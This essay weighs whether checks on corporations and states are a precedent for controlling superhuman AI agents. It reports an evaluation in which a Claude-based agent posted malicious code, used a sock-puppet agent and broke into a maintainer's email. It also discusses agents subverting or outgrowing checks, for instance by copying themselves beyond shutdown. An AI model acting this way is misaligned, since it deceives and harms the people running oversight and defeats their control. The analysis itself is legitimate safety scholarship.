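# Corporations and states as precedents for institutions checking superhuman agents

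## The argument from corporations and states

Corporations and states can do things that no single person can. They outlive their founders, employ thousands or millions of people, and pursue aims that their own members and the public may not share. Courts, regulators, legislatures, auditors and rival powers still sometimes hold them to rules. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this as a precedent. They argue that if institutions can keep companies and governments roughly under control, they might do the same with AI systems more capable than any human. Other writers reply that this has worked only because companies and governments consist of people and face rivals of similar strength, and that neither condition necessarily holds for AI.

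The debate concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that does by itself software work that usually takes a skilled engineer. A superhuman agent outperforms any individual human at many of the tasks that matter for gaining and using power, but need not outperform humanity as a whole. An agent is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people it ought to serve. An institutional check is a rule, office or body that can detect, block or punish an actor's conduct, such as a tax office, a court or a speed limit enforced by police. A country has the rule of law if general rules bind the powerful in practice, including its rulers.

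### Hinton's remark and a reply

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, has made the pessimistic case. He said in Toronto in November 2026 that there are "not many examples in nature" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He compared human supervision of advanced AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. In an earlier interview with Lazarus for *The Spectator*, he said the only exception he knew of was a baby controlling its mother. The baby gets its way because the mother innately finds its crying hard to bear.

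That exception depends on the mother's own motives. Nobody compels her, and the baby has no sanction beyond crying. Hinton's favoured remedy is to build something like maternal instincts into AI, and he told Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, that he does not expect people to keep control simply by outthinking it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes a related hope among legal scholars, who want AI agents to absorb legal norms and so become law-abiding by disposition. An institutional check, by contrast, has to work on an actor that would rather do something else.

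Hinton also wants institutions. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he called for independent evaluators to test models on the government's behalf, and compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Such evaluators would mostly be checking the companies that build AI, which are familiar human organisations. Checking an AI agent already at work in the world is a separate problem, and the history of corporations and states might help with that one.

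Aleksandr Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, responds to Hinton's claim that less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. He writes that this is arguably false because people already control nation states and large corporations. These bodies pool their members' skills and knowledge, achieve more innovation and influence than any individual can, and can do enormous damage, as when a state starts a war. Humanity has still managed to steer them, imperfectly, mostly to its own benefit.

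But Bowkis adds a condition that makes these precedents much less reassuring. He says people have controlled dangerous, powerful bodies only by getting a similarly powerful body to apply penalties and rewards to them. His examples are sanctions by one state against another and European Union legislation against social media companies over misinformation, and he grants that neither method has always succeeded. So on his account a weak party never controls a strong one by itself. It relies on another strong party, which it must already have some influence over. Citizens can use a government against an oil company because elections, courts and the government's own staff give them influence over the government.

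Bowkis draws the natural lesson that capable AI systems should be set against each other. He points to debate, a proposed training method in which two similar models argue opposite sides before a human judge and only one can win. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to sustain against an able opponent. He adds that a human may not be able to judge an argument between two sufficiently powerful models. The original difficulty then returns, because the weaker party still needs some leverage over at least one of the stronger ones.

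### Corporations as a test of the case for catastrophe

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses companies differently, to test whether the standard argument for existential risk from AI is valid. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Grace outlines the argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, most of the goals they might end up with would be disastrous by human standards, because good goals are hard to specify and harder to instil, and because nearly any goal gives its holder a reason to gather resources. Third, systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power.

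Grace then rewrites the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". A couple of parts do not carry over (corporations do not come out of machine learning, for example), but she thinks these are not essential. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that society would want. Maximising revenue could serve a firm well for years before the firm used its influence to do blatant harm. Companies also have more intelligence and resources than individuals do. The argument therefore implies that corporations will wreck the future, which hardly anyone believes. If an argument of this form leads from acceptable premises to a conclusion that looks false, it is missing something.

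In the actual world, she sees large, power-seeking organisations whose goals are plainly not those of humanity. They cause problems that people and organised groups are able "to keep under control, for some definition of 'under control'". The qualification leaves open how much control there is.

Grace also allows that corporations may differ from AI in ways that defeat the comparison. Corporations are made of humans, so people can rein them in somewhat. They may not be smart enough to be a mortal danger, or coherent enough to act consistently on one set of goals. She argues that anyone who relies on these differences has to add them to the argument about AI and show that they hold. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein tried to do this in a published reply. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly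 likely.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) had earlier used the likeness between companies and AI for nearly the opposite purpose in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang did not believe that such fears reflected a real threat. He thought technologists found the story plausible because they worked inside machines that already behave this way, with no insight into what they are doing, and "we just call them corporations". He wrote that a company's leaders can presumably stop to ask whether its course is a good one, but that capitalism does not reward them for it. He was worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

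Chiang and Grace agree that companies resemble the AI of the frightening stories, but disagree about whether companies are under control. *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply, concedes that the three firms have market power but argues that considerable antitrust scrutiny forces them to hold back in using it. This claim can be tested against the history of antitrust enforcement.

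Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the likeness but objected to the inference. He explained that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, which push towards a target and disregard whatever it leaves out. Facebook's employees all know that others value meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander argued, however, that a predicted thing's resemblance to a familiar one cannot show that it will never arrive. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that there will be no fusion power. Some commenters under his post protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had used AI only as a way to discuss it. That seems a fair reading of the essay, but it does not affect Alexander's logical point.

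His Facebook example is also a problem for optimists. If an organisation made up entirely of people can disregard what all of them know matters, then having human members does not by itself give a group humane aims. Having human members might still make the group easier to stop, because people can refuse orders, leak documents or resign.

### The four premises

Put together from these exchanges, the hopeful argument has four premises:

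1. Corporations and states are superhuman in the relevant sense.
2. Their aims diverge from the public's.
3. Institutions have kept them within tolerable bounds.
4. What did so would also work on AI agents.

The first is the least disputed. Kolt almost takes it for granted, observing that human law has long dealt with harm from "entities with superhuman capabilities, namely corporations and governments". The doubt is about the kind of superiority, because an organisation can exceed every one of its members in knowledge, reach and lifespan and still think no faster than a committee.

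The precedent is useful only if the second premise is true, but the truer that premise is, the more the argument depends on the third. Grace notes that corporate goals overlap with human ones enough for many people to broadly favour the existence of corporations. The good outcomes therefore have two possible explanations. Checks may have restrained organisations that would otherwise have done terrible things, or most organisations may have wanted nothing terrible most of the time, since they make their money by selling people what they want to buy. Only the first explanation supports optimism about badly misaligned AI agents. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which a powerful body clearly wanted something the public did not and had the means to pursue it.

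Kolt describes the law's record on the third premise as mixed, which is a deliberate understatement. He lists questions that remain unsettled after centuries, including what standard of care to expect of a "reasonable corporation" and whether a government can have a guilty mind.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least evidence. Checks mostly work through incentives. Grace points out that even people with evil inclinations usually do nothing too objectionable, because it would not be in their interest. She describes a range of values that a society can live with as long as the incentives hold. She thinks this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures such as advanced AI, though still of some size. Nobody has measured how much narrower it is.

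Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to expect more than a gradual narrowing. He discusses AI systems in governing roles, such as an authority with binding powers over a limited field, but the reasoning extends to AI agents that people are trying to regulate. Democracies already delegate to bodies that know more than their overseers, such as central banks and constitutional courts. This delegation works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the powers back. If the gap in ability becomes radical, the relationship could invert, with the agent understanding its overseers far better than they understand it.

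Rost adds that checks which used to fail separately would then fail together, because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. Suppose, as an invented example, that a court, an auditor and a legislative committee each miss one abuse in ten. If their failures are independent, one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same abuses because none of them can follow what the agent did, one in ten does. Correlation alone therefore lets through a hundred times as many abuses, with each check no worse than before.

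### Subverting a check and outgrowing it

An actor can defeat a check by subverting it or by outgrowing it. It subverts a check by disabling or redirecting it from within, for instance by influencing the people who run it. A restaurant owner might give a health inspector free lunches for years until the inspector ignores the rats. An actor outgrows a check by becoming so strong that the worst the check can do no longer matters. A delivery company might earn so much by double parking that it pays the tickets as a running cost, even if the traffic wardens are honest and write every ticket.

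AI agents have already attempted subversion. Field reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account, given in Toronto, of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, to complete a challenge. The project's human maintainers were an obstacle, so the agent set up a second agent to pose as a user of the product and vouch for the request, and it broke into a maintainer's email. A volunteer who reviews code is a very small institution, but the agent, like the restaurant owner, targeted the person who runs the check.

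Subversion does not require deceit, or even a plan. Kolt points out that an agent that helps write or enforce the rules governing it could make them more lenient, for example by drafting looser cryptocurrency regulations that allow its own transactions. He also cites a case in which people invited such involvement. Several Claude models contributed to the document that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, and wrote the first draft of many parts.

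Whether an offender has outgrown its sanctions depends on the strongest one available, which is seldom the first one it meets. If parking tickets don't deter a company, the city can tow its vans, and a court can seize them. A state with police and prisons backs nearly every check on a company, so a company that outgrows one sanction usually meets a heavier one. An AI agent would outgrow a shutdown order if copies of it were running on machines that no human could reach, and it is unclear what heavier sanction would come next. The agent need not bear anyone ill will. According to Ma, Hinton expects that a system much smarter than people would often take control simply because that is the way to get things done.

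A government can guard against subversion by rotating inspectors, paying them properly, and having a second office watch the first. None of this helps against an actor that has become too strong for the check. To deal with that, a government has to find a heavier sanction or limit the actor's strength beforehand, while the existing sanctions still work.

### What would count as success

"Partly constrained" can describe a success or a disaster, depending on the harm. Suppose a factory discharges more waste into a river than its permit allows. An inspector discovers this in the third year, the firm pays a fine and installs filters, and the river may recover. The check failed for two years but still did its job, because the damage was limited and the regulator had another chance to act. When people say that the law controls corporations, much of what they mean is control of this kind, which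 can work despite early failures.

Institutions get no second try at checking an agent that can cause irreversible harm. Bowkis notes in passing that even a small failure rate is a serious concern with a capable enough misaligned AI. Egan reports a similar point from Hinton, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. A check that works 99 times out of 100 would be excellent for the factory, but over a hundred independent occasions it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once.

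A check may be enough if it makes attempting a catastrophe look like a bad choice, even if the attempt remains physically possible. Grace observes that for almost any human goal, seizing control of the world is far less efficient than ordinary ways of getting what one wants, and she sees no settled reason to assume that this is different for every AI system. If the same is true of AI systems, fairly ordinary deterrence could work for a long time, but if that changes as agents become more capable, a good record up to that point would give little warning.

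Companies are a poor guide for this stricter standard, because few have ever been able to do irreversible harm on a large scale. States have been able to, and have sometimes done it, which is one reason some writers think they are the better comparison.

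## In what ways corporations and states exceed any individual

A corporation or a state could exceed an individual by having more resources, lasting longer, working on more tasks at once, making better single judgements, thinking faster, or being better at improving its own reasoning. Large organisations clearly have the first three advantages over any person. It is much less clear whether they also think better or faster, and that question matters more because fears about superhuman AI mostly concern an opponent that could outthink people.

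### Organisations as artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, argues that states and companies are artificial agents that people built centuries before computers. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an "artificial man", an automaton like a watch but larger and stronger than its makers. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than the individuals in them, and he wanted a mechanism that would keep working even with a fool in charge. Runciman accepts this and places the state's superiority "not in the realm of thought but in the realm of consequences". A cabinet may reason no better than any other dozen people, but it can send an army abroad.

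Organisations can also outlast everyone in them. Runciman's longest-lived example is the Catholic Church, which is two thousand years old. He thinks modern states and companies differ from such older bodies mainly because people can copy them. Roughly the same design works in Denmark and South Korea, with entirely different people staffing it.

Companies die, though it is unclear how much this weakens them. In an online exchange, *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, one participant argued that a long life helps a firm build reputation and expertise. Another replied that death matters less for a company than for a person, because buyers can take over the useful parts.

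Runciman considers the objection that a state or company is just the people in it. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a more exact answer. List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like things to be, and can act on the two together. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. So does a firm that forecasts demand, aims at profit and opens a factory. A group agent is an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way that can't be reduced to any one member.

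List argues that group agents are real. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If nobody can explain what these bodies do without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to believe they are agents. Pedestrians on a street, by contrast, are not an agent, and List considers even workers on strike together to be cooperating individuals. He also suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social instead of electronic hardware.

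### A judgement that most members reject

The best-known reason for thinking that a group's view can come apart from its members' views is a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows:

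| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, which contradicts the law it is applying. The court can avoid this by letting the vote on liability decide, but then it has no coherent reasons for its ruling. Or it can vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from them, in which case it finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree.

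A group can even be committed to a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so two of the three accept each point. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but a company that adopts the majority view on each point is committed to making it.

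List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that turn members' judgements into group judgements, accept any combination of rational individual views, give every member equal weight, and treat every proposition in the same way. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts).

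Real groups therefore give something up. They may talk until their members' views converge, hand the decision to a chair or a board, or settle some questions first and derive the rest from those answers, as the court does when it votes on the premises. Company directors usually have the authority to keep the firm's positions consistent, unless the shareholders revolt.

A group's commitments can also become inconsistent over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting any other spending, with a different majority each time. A person who notices that their commitments clash can reconsider them, but a party needs a procedure for noticing the clash and then enough votes to resolve it. This is a large part of why groups are often less coherent than people.

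Philosophers disagree about how much the dilemma proves. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests this empirically by comparing the force as precedent of rationales in a court's rulings that a majority of its members supported with that of the rationales' stated premises, which only a minority supported. Equal force would have suggested that the court had attitudes separate from those of its members. The study found no such separation.

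Members can also manipulate the procedure. If Judge 1 wants the defendant to go free and knows that the court will vote on the premises, he can pretend to doubt the contract. The majority on that point then flips, and the defendant goes free. The court's apparent judgement may therefore be the result of manoeuvres among its members.

The dilemma both helps and hurts the hopeful argument from corporations. Incoherence makes an organisation worse at carrying out a long and harmful plan, which may explain some of the apparent success of institutional checks. But decent members don't make a group safe if it can commit itself to something they all oppose. The theorem doesn't require the members to be human, so a committee of AI agents with differing judgements would face the same problem.

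### Work that divides and work that does not

How much better an organisation thinks than an individual depends heavily on the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay from an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts designing an aircraft with playing Go. Thousands of Boeing engineers, each working on a part, can together produce a far better passenger aircraft than any one of them could. At Go in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and it would probably have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against the rest of the world, which chose its moves by vote.

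The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies this distinction to companies and concludes that they come close only to the collective kind. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the job splits into pieces that one person can handle. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, because that job didn't split this way and Einstein's thinking was qualitatively better.

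Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has tried to show why adding people helps so little with ideas. In his toy model, everyone in a group proposes an idea and the group uses the best one. Suppose that the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two ideas then averages about 111, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. If all eight billion people on Earth contributed, the best idea would average only about 230. (Miles quoted smaller gains, about 25 per cent for a hundred people, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. The pattern of diminishing returns is the same.)

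Even this model overestimates real companies, because people's ideas resemble one another and a thousand colleagues do not provide a thousand independent attempts. The model also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. Miles thinks the ability to recognise good ideas is often the tighter limit, citing the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be close to decisive. If a junior member of a human Go team had proposed that move, the team would almost certainly have rejected it. A company is therefore limited to ideas that some member can think of and that the people in charge can recognise as good.

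Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Outsiders can often see a better way for a company to get what it wants. This makes companies easier to supervise. When people devise a tax scheme, others with similar training can work out what it does.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* takes a more generous view of organisations. It counts them as intelligences because economists can model their preferences and because they are powerful at getting results. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, had objected to its author that organisations are less versatile than human beings. This seems right about any one organisation, but it matters less here because a company can gain power without being able to write novels. Judging strategy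 and reading an opponent's intentions are more relevant skills, and a company is roughly as good at them as the people whose advice it follows.

### Speed and self-improvement

People who call organisations fast or slow may mean different things. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Posting a hard disk moves a vast amount of data, but the first byte may take two days to arrive. Similarly, a large company can process a million insurance claims a month and still take half a year to choose a new logo.

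Hiring more people raises throughput but does little to reduce latency when each step depends on the one before. A group cannot react faster than its slowest necessary member, and meetings usually slow it further. Miles thinks this is a big part of why companies are controllable, since even governments can sometimes move quickly enough to deal with them. An AI system could combine a large company's throughput with reactions far quicker than any person's, and no regulator has ever dealt with a general intelligence that has both.

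Companies are also poor at improving how they think. According to Arbital, very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Such markets can produce good forecasts but may embarrass overconfident managers. More fundamentally, nearly all of a company's intelligence sits in its employees' brains, which the company cannot redesign. It can train, replace or reorganise people, but Arbital notes that attempts at deeper reform tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI system, by contrast, might work directly on its own algorithms, and each improvement could help it find the next.

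The most alarming scenarios, in which a small lead over rival projects turns into a very large one, depend on that possibility. How much a system would gain from each round of improvement is an open question, and we can't answer it from the history of companies because they have never been able to improve themselves in this way.

### AI systems in 2026 on the same scale

Current AI systems already have something like an organisation's capacity for parallel work. In September 2026 OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents on a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, spending millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The money and machines belonged to OpenAI, so such agents still depend on a company, at least for resources.

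*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes such agents working together on a large project. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. At one stage 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or some 20 lines a minute each. None of that code worked at first, and much of the remaining time went on repairs, guided by a test suite with a million checks.

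The copies did not coordinate well on their own. About two minutes into the first full run, one set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another restored changes, and a third discarded changes, so Sumner had to ban the commands they had used. He also split the work much as a firm would, with one Claude writing each piece of code and at least two others checking it for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner had found that the Claude that wrote the code was biased toward getting it accepted.

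When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude revise the procedure that produced the code. Companies can improve themselves in the same way, by reorganising work without changing the workers' abilities. The project came close to going further, because Claude Code, the programming tool Sumner used to run it, itself runs on Bun.

Mathematics provides the best evidence about the quality of single judgements. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) recounts that Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991 and mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case by 2019. The models proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other well-known conjectures, and a computer-checkable version followed a day later. The proof looks much more like general relativity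 than like aircraft design, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and adding more of them would not obviously have solved it.

Such results did not always need a huge effort, either. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the use of thousands of agents per problem. The model failed on most of the problems, but no human mathematician works across so many fields at that pace.

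Proofs are an unusually favourable case because a computer can check them, so the limit Miles describes, that somebody has to recognise the good idea, hardly applies. It still applies to work that a computer can't check, such as political strategy, and an agent trying to gain power would face a lot of that work. Such an agent might settle for its first plan, or prefer its own plan to a better human one, and success at proofs is weak evidence that it would not.

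### Where the precedent applies

Courts and regulators have centuries of experience with opponents that have more money and staff than they do and can outlast a hostile minister. If AI agents become dangerous mainly because they are numerous and well funded, that experience is relevant and Grace's comparison with corporations is strong. Such agents would be a fairly familiar kind of problem if they were also mediocre at strategy.

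A government that takes a company to court may have less money and fewer lawyers, but it can hire lawyers who are just as clever. Corporations and states provide no precedent for checking an actor whose plans no human expert could follow, one that finishes acting before an inspection begins, or one that becomes more capable between inspections by redesigning how it thinks. AI systems' plans have been beyond experts' understanding only in narrow fields such as Go, and the mathematical results of 2026 do not settle how soon this might happen in strategy or persuasion.

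## How law constrains corporations and how they evade it

A government can try to change a company's behaviour by acting against the company or the people who run it. The company may have to pay fines to the state or damages to whoever it harmed. A regulator can withdraw its licence, which would stop a bank from taking deposits, and a court can dissolve it. Prosecutors and private claimants can also pursue directors and staff personally, which may end in a fine, a ban from office or prison.

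The most severe of these measures is hard to use on a large firm. In 2002 a US jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, after its staff had shredded documents about their client Enron. The firm, which was already losing clients, stopped auditing public companies and collapsed, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. US prosecutors are reluctant to destroy big employers, so they often offer a deferred prosecution agreement instead, under which they drop the charges if the company pays, reforms and commits no further offence for some years. Boeing got one in 2021 after two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed. In practice, most corporate punishment is therefore financial.

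### When a fine deters

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view criminals do not need unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. For a company deciding whether to break a rule, the theory reduces to a short condition. The breach pays if

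gain > chance of detection × penalty

where detection includes conviction. Suppose a chemical firm could save $100 million by dumping its waste illegally, and the chance of detection is one in three. A fine of $200 million would cost the firm only about $67 million on average, so dumping pays. To deter the firm, the fine has to exceed $300 million.

Now suppose that everything the firm owns, including the $100 million it saved, is worth $150 million. However large the fine, the firm cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is at most a third of $150 million, or $50 million, which is half of what it stands to gain, so no fine will deter it. The government would have to raise the chance of detection above two in three or threaten something other than a fine. In general, fines cannot deter a firm when the chance of detection is lower than the gain divided by the firm's assets.

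A court can threaten a person who is too poor to pay a fine with prison, but it can't imprison a company, so the company's wealth limits how severe the threat can be. The law professor John Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). The title comes from Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, who supposedly asked how a corporation could have a conscience when it had no soul to damn and no body to kick. Coffee notes that Pope Innocent IV had earlier banned the excommunication of corporations because they had no souls to lose.

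Coffee thought the trap would be common because most corporate crimes are easy to hide. Someone who buys a carcinogenic product may never learn of the danger, and it is seldom possible to tell which factory polluted a river. Price-fixing is harder to hide because it involves several companies and many employees, any of whom might talk, and new competitors keep arriving who must be bribed or beaten. Coffee thought some offences could realistically bring in $10 million or more with less than a 10 per cent chance of detection. Only fines above $100 million could deter those offences, and few companies at the time could have paid that much. The largest firms today could, so the trap is now mainly a problem with smaller firms that gamble on a large gain.

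Judges may also refuse to impose a large enough fine because the cost falls on shareholders, creditors, workers who lose their jobs, and customers if the company can raise its prices, few of whom had anything to do with the crime. After the price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was well under one per cent of its profit. A company facing a heavy fine can also warn politicians and unions that it may have to close local plants, and they will then plead with the court on its behalf.

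Heavy penalties can hurt innocent companies too. In Coffee's example, a firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit. Its expected loss is $3 million, so it has reason to settle for $2.5 million even if it did nothing wrong.

Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given that police, courts and prisons are expensive, and looked for the level of enforcement that would minimize the total loss. This approach is sensible for crimes like Coffee's imaginary cartel, which adds three cents to the price of a bag of potato chips, but it is much less reassuring for irreversible harms.

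### Why managers have to be liable too

Becker's condition, when applied to a company, treats it as one decision-maker. Coffee's more important argument is that the decision to break the law is usually made by a middle manager with his own incentives. Headquarters sets a profit target for his division, lets him choose the methods, and replaces him if he misses the target. Senior executives rarely order a crime and may prefer not to hear the details of how he meets the target.

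Coffee illustrates this with a manager who can win an arms contract by bribing a foreign official. The manager thinks a criminal conviction would be three times as bad as losing his job, but he puts the chance of conviction at 25 per cent if he pays the bribe and the chance of dismissal at 75 per cent if he doesn't. The two threats are equal (three times 25 is 75), so slightly more pressure from headquarters would lead him to pay it. The company itself might consider the crime far too risky, but raising the fine on the company does little to change the manager's choice, because the fine affects him only indirectly.

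Making the manager personally liable avoids the deterrence trap, since a court can send him to prison however little money he has. A smaller threat can also deter him, because he usually gains far less from the crime than the company does. Even so, Coffee opposed punishing only individuals. Large companies can replace middle managers easily, so senior executives could express shock, let the culprit take the blame and give his successor the same target. Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue the firm and the individual together.

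He also proposed that courts collect very large fines in shares instead of cash. The convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime, which would sell them. This "equity fine" would dilute the existing shareholders' stake but leave the company's cash untouched, so workers would be less likely to suffer. It could also be much larger than a cash fine, because most companies are worth far more than their available cash. Managers would dislike it because their stock options would lose value and because the sale of a large block of shares makes a hostile takeover easier.

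All of this depends on people inside the company fearing prison, poverty or unemployment. If an AI agent worked without such people, only the weaker legal constraints would remain, unless somebody found a way to punish the agent itself.

### How much fraud goes undetected

The chance of detection is the hardest part of Becker's condition to measure, because nobody can count undetected crimes. Coffee cites a *Fortune* survey in which 11 per cent of 1,043 major companies had been involved in bribery, price-fixing or another serious offence between 1970 and 1980, but that figure covers only the offences that came to light.

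Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that exposing fraud often depends on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on the investors, auditors and securities regulators one would expect to find it. In later work, the same economists tried to estimate how common fraud is by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment, an event that happens to sort firms into groups much as a researcher might have done.

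In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of the large listed companies in the United States. When it collapsed, these companies had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully. Journalists were looking for the next Enron, and so were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Companies with other auditors attracted less suspicion. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, and counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

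Their reasoning requires that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both are true, comparing the two groups gives the normal chance that fraud is detected. To use invented numbers, if investigators exposed fraud at six in every hundred former Andersen clients and two in every hundred other firms, then normal scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

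The best estimate of the detection rate was one in three, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The evidence supports the first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other firms. They had looked similar on eight measures before the collapse, and the gap in exposed fraud disappeared again between 2004 and 2006. The second assumption, that the new auditors caught all the fraud, is probably too strong. They must have missed some, so the true detection rate would be even lower.

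Between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies in an average year were engaged in securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the share of fraud that gets detected gives an estimate of about 10 per cent for all such fraud. For accounting misstatements more serious than clerical errors, the estimate is 41 per cent, though many of these may have been minor. Most of the exposed frauds were only alleged, because companies almost always settled before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

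The economists then estimated the cost to shareholders. Drawing on earlier studies, they assumed that fraud costs a company 25 per cent of its market value if exposed and about 11 per cent if hidden, or about 16 per cent on average. If a tenth of companies are committing fraud, the annual cost is 1.6 per cent of the value of all listed shares, or $254 billion in 2004. They put the equivalent for 2021 at $830 billion, but this assumes that fraud was still as common as it was around the turn of the century.

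About 90 per cent of large companies in a given year were apparently not committing securities fraud, even though they would probably have got away with it. Fear of the one-in-three chance of being caught may explain some of this restraint, so these results do not show that the law is useless. But many managers may simply not have wanted to defraud anyone, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Much of the fraud also damaged the company whose managers committed it, which supports Coffee's point that threatening the company can fail to deter the person making the decision.

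### Hiding a breach: Volkswagen

Legal evasion means escaping a law's purpose by hiding a breach, exploiting the law's wording or moving to another jurisdiction. Influencing the regulator is a separate method, because it changes the check itself. Volkswagen hid a breach by selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year, and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

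Official tests could not catch Volkswagen's cheating because its diesel cars ran clean during the tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put measuring equipment into several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. Regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale, which led Volkswagen to admit the cheating in September 2015, before it had been fined.

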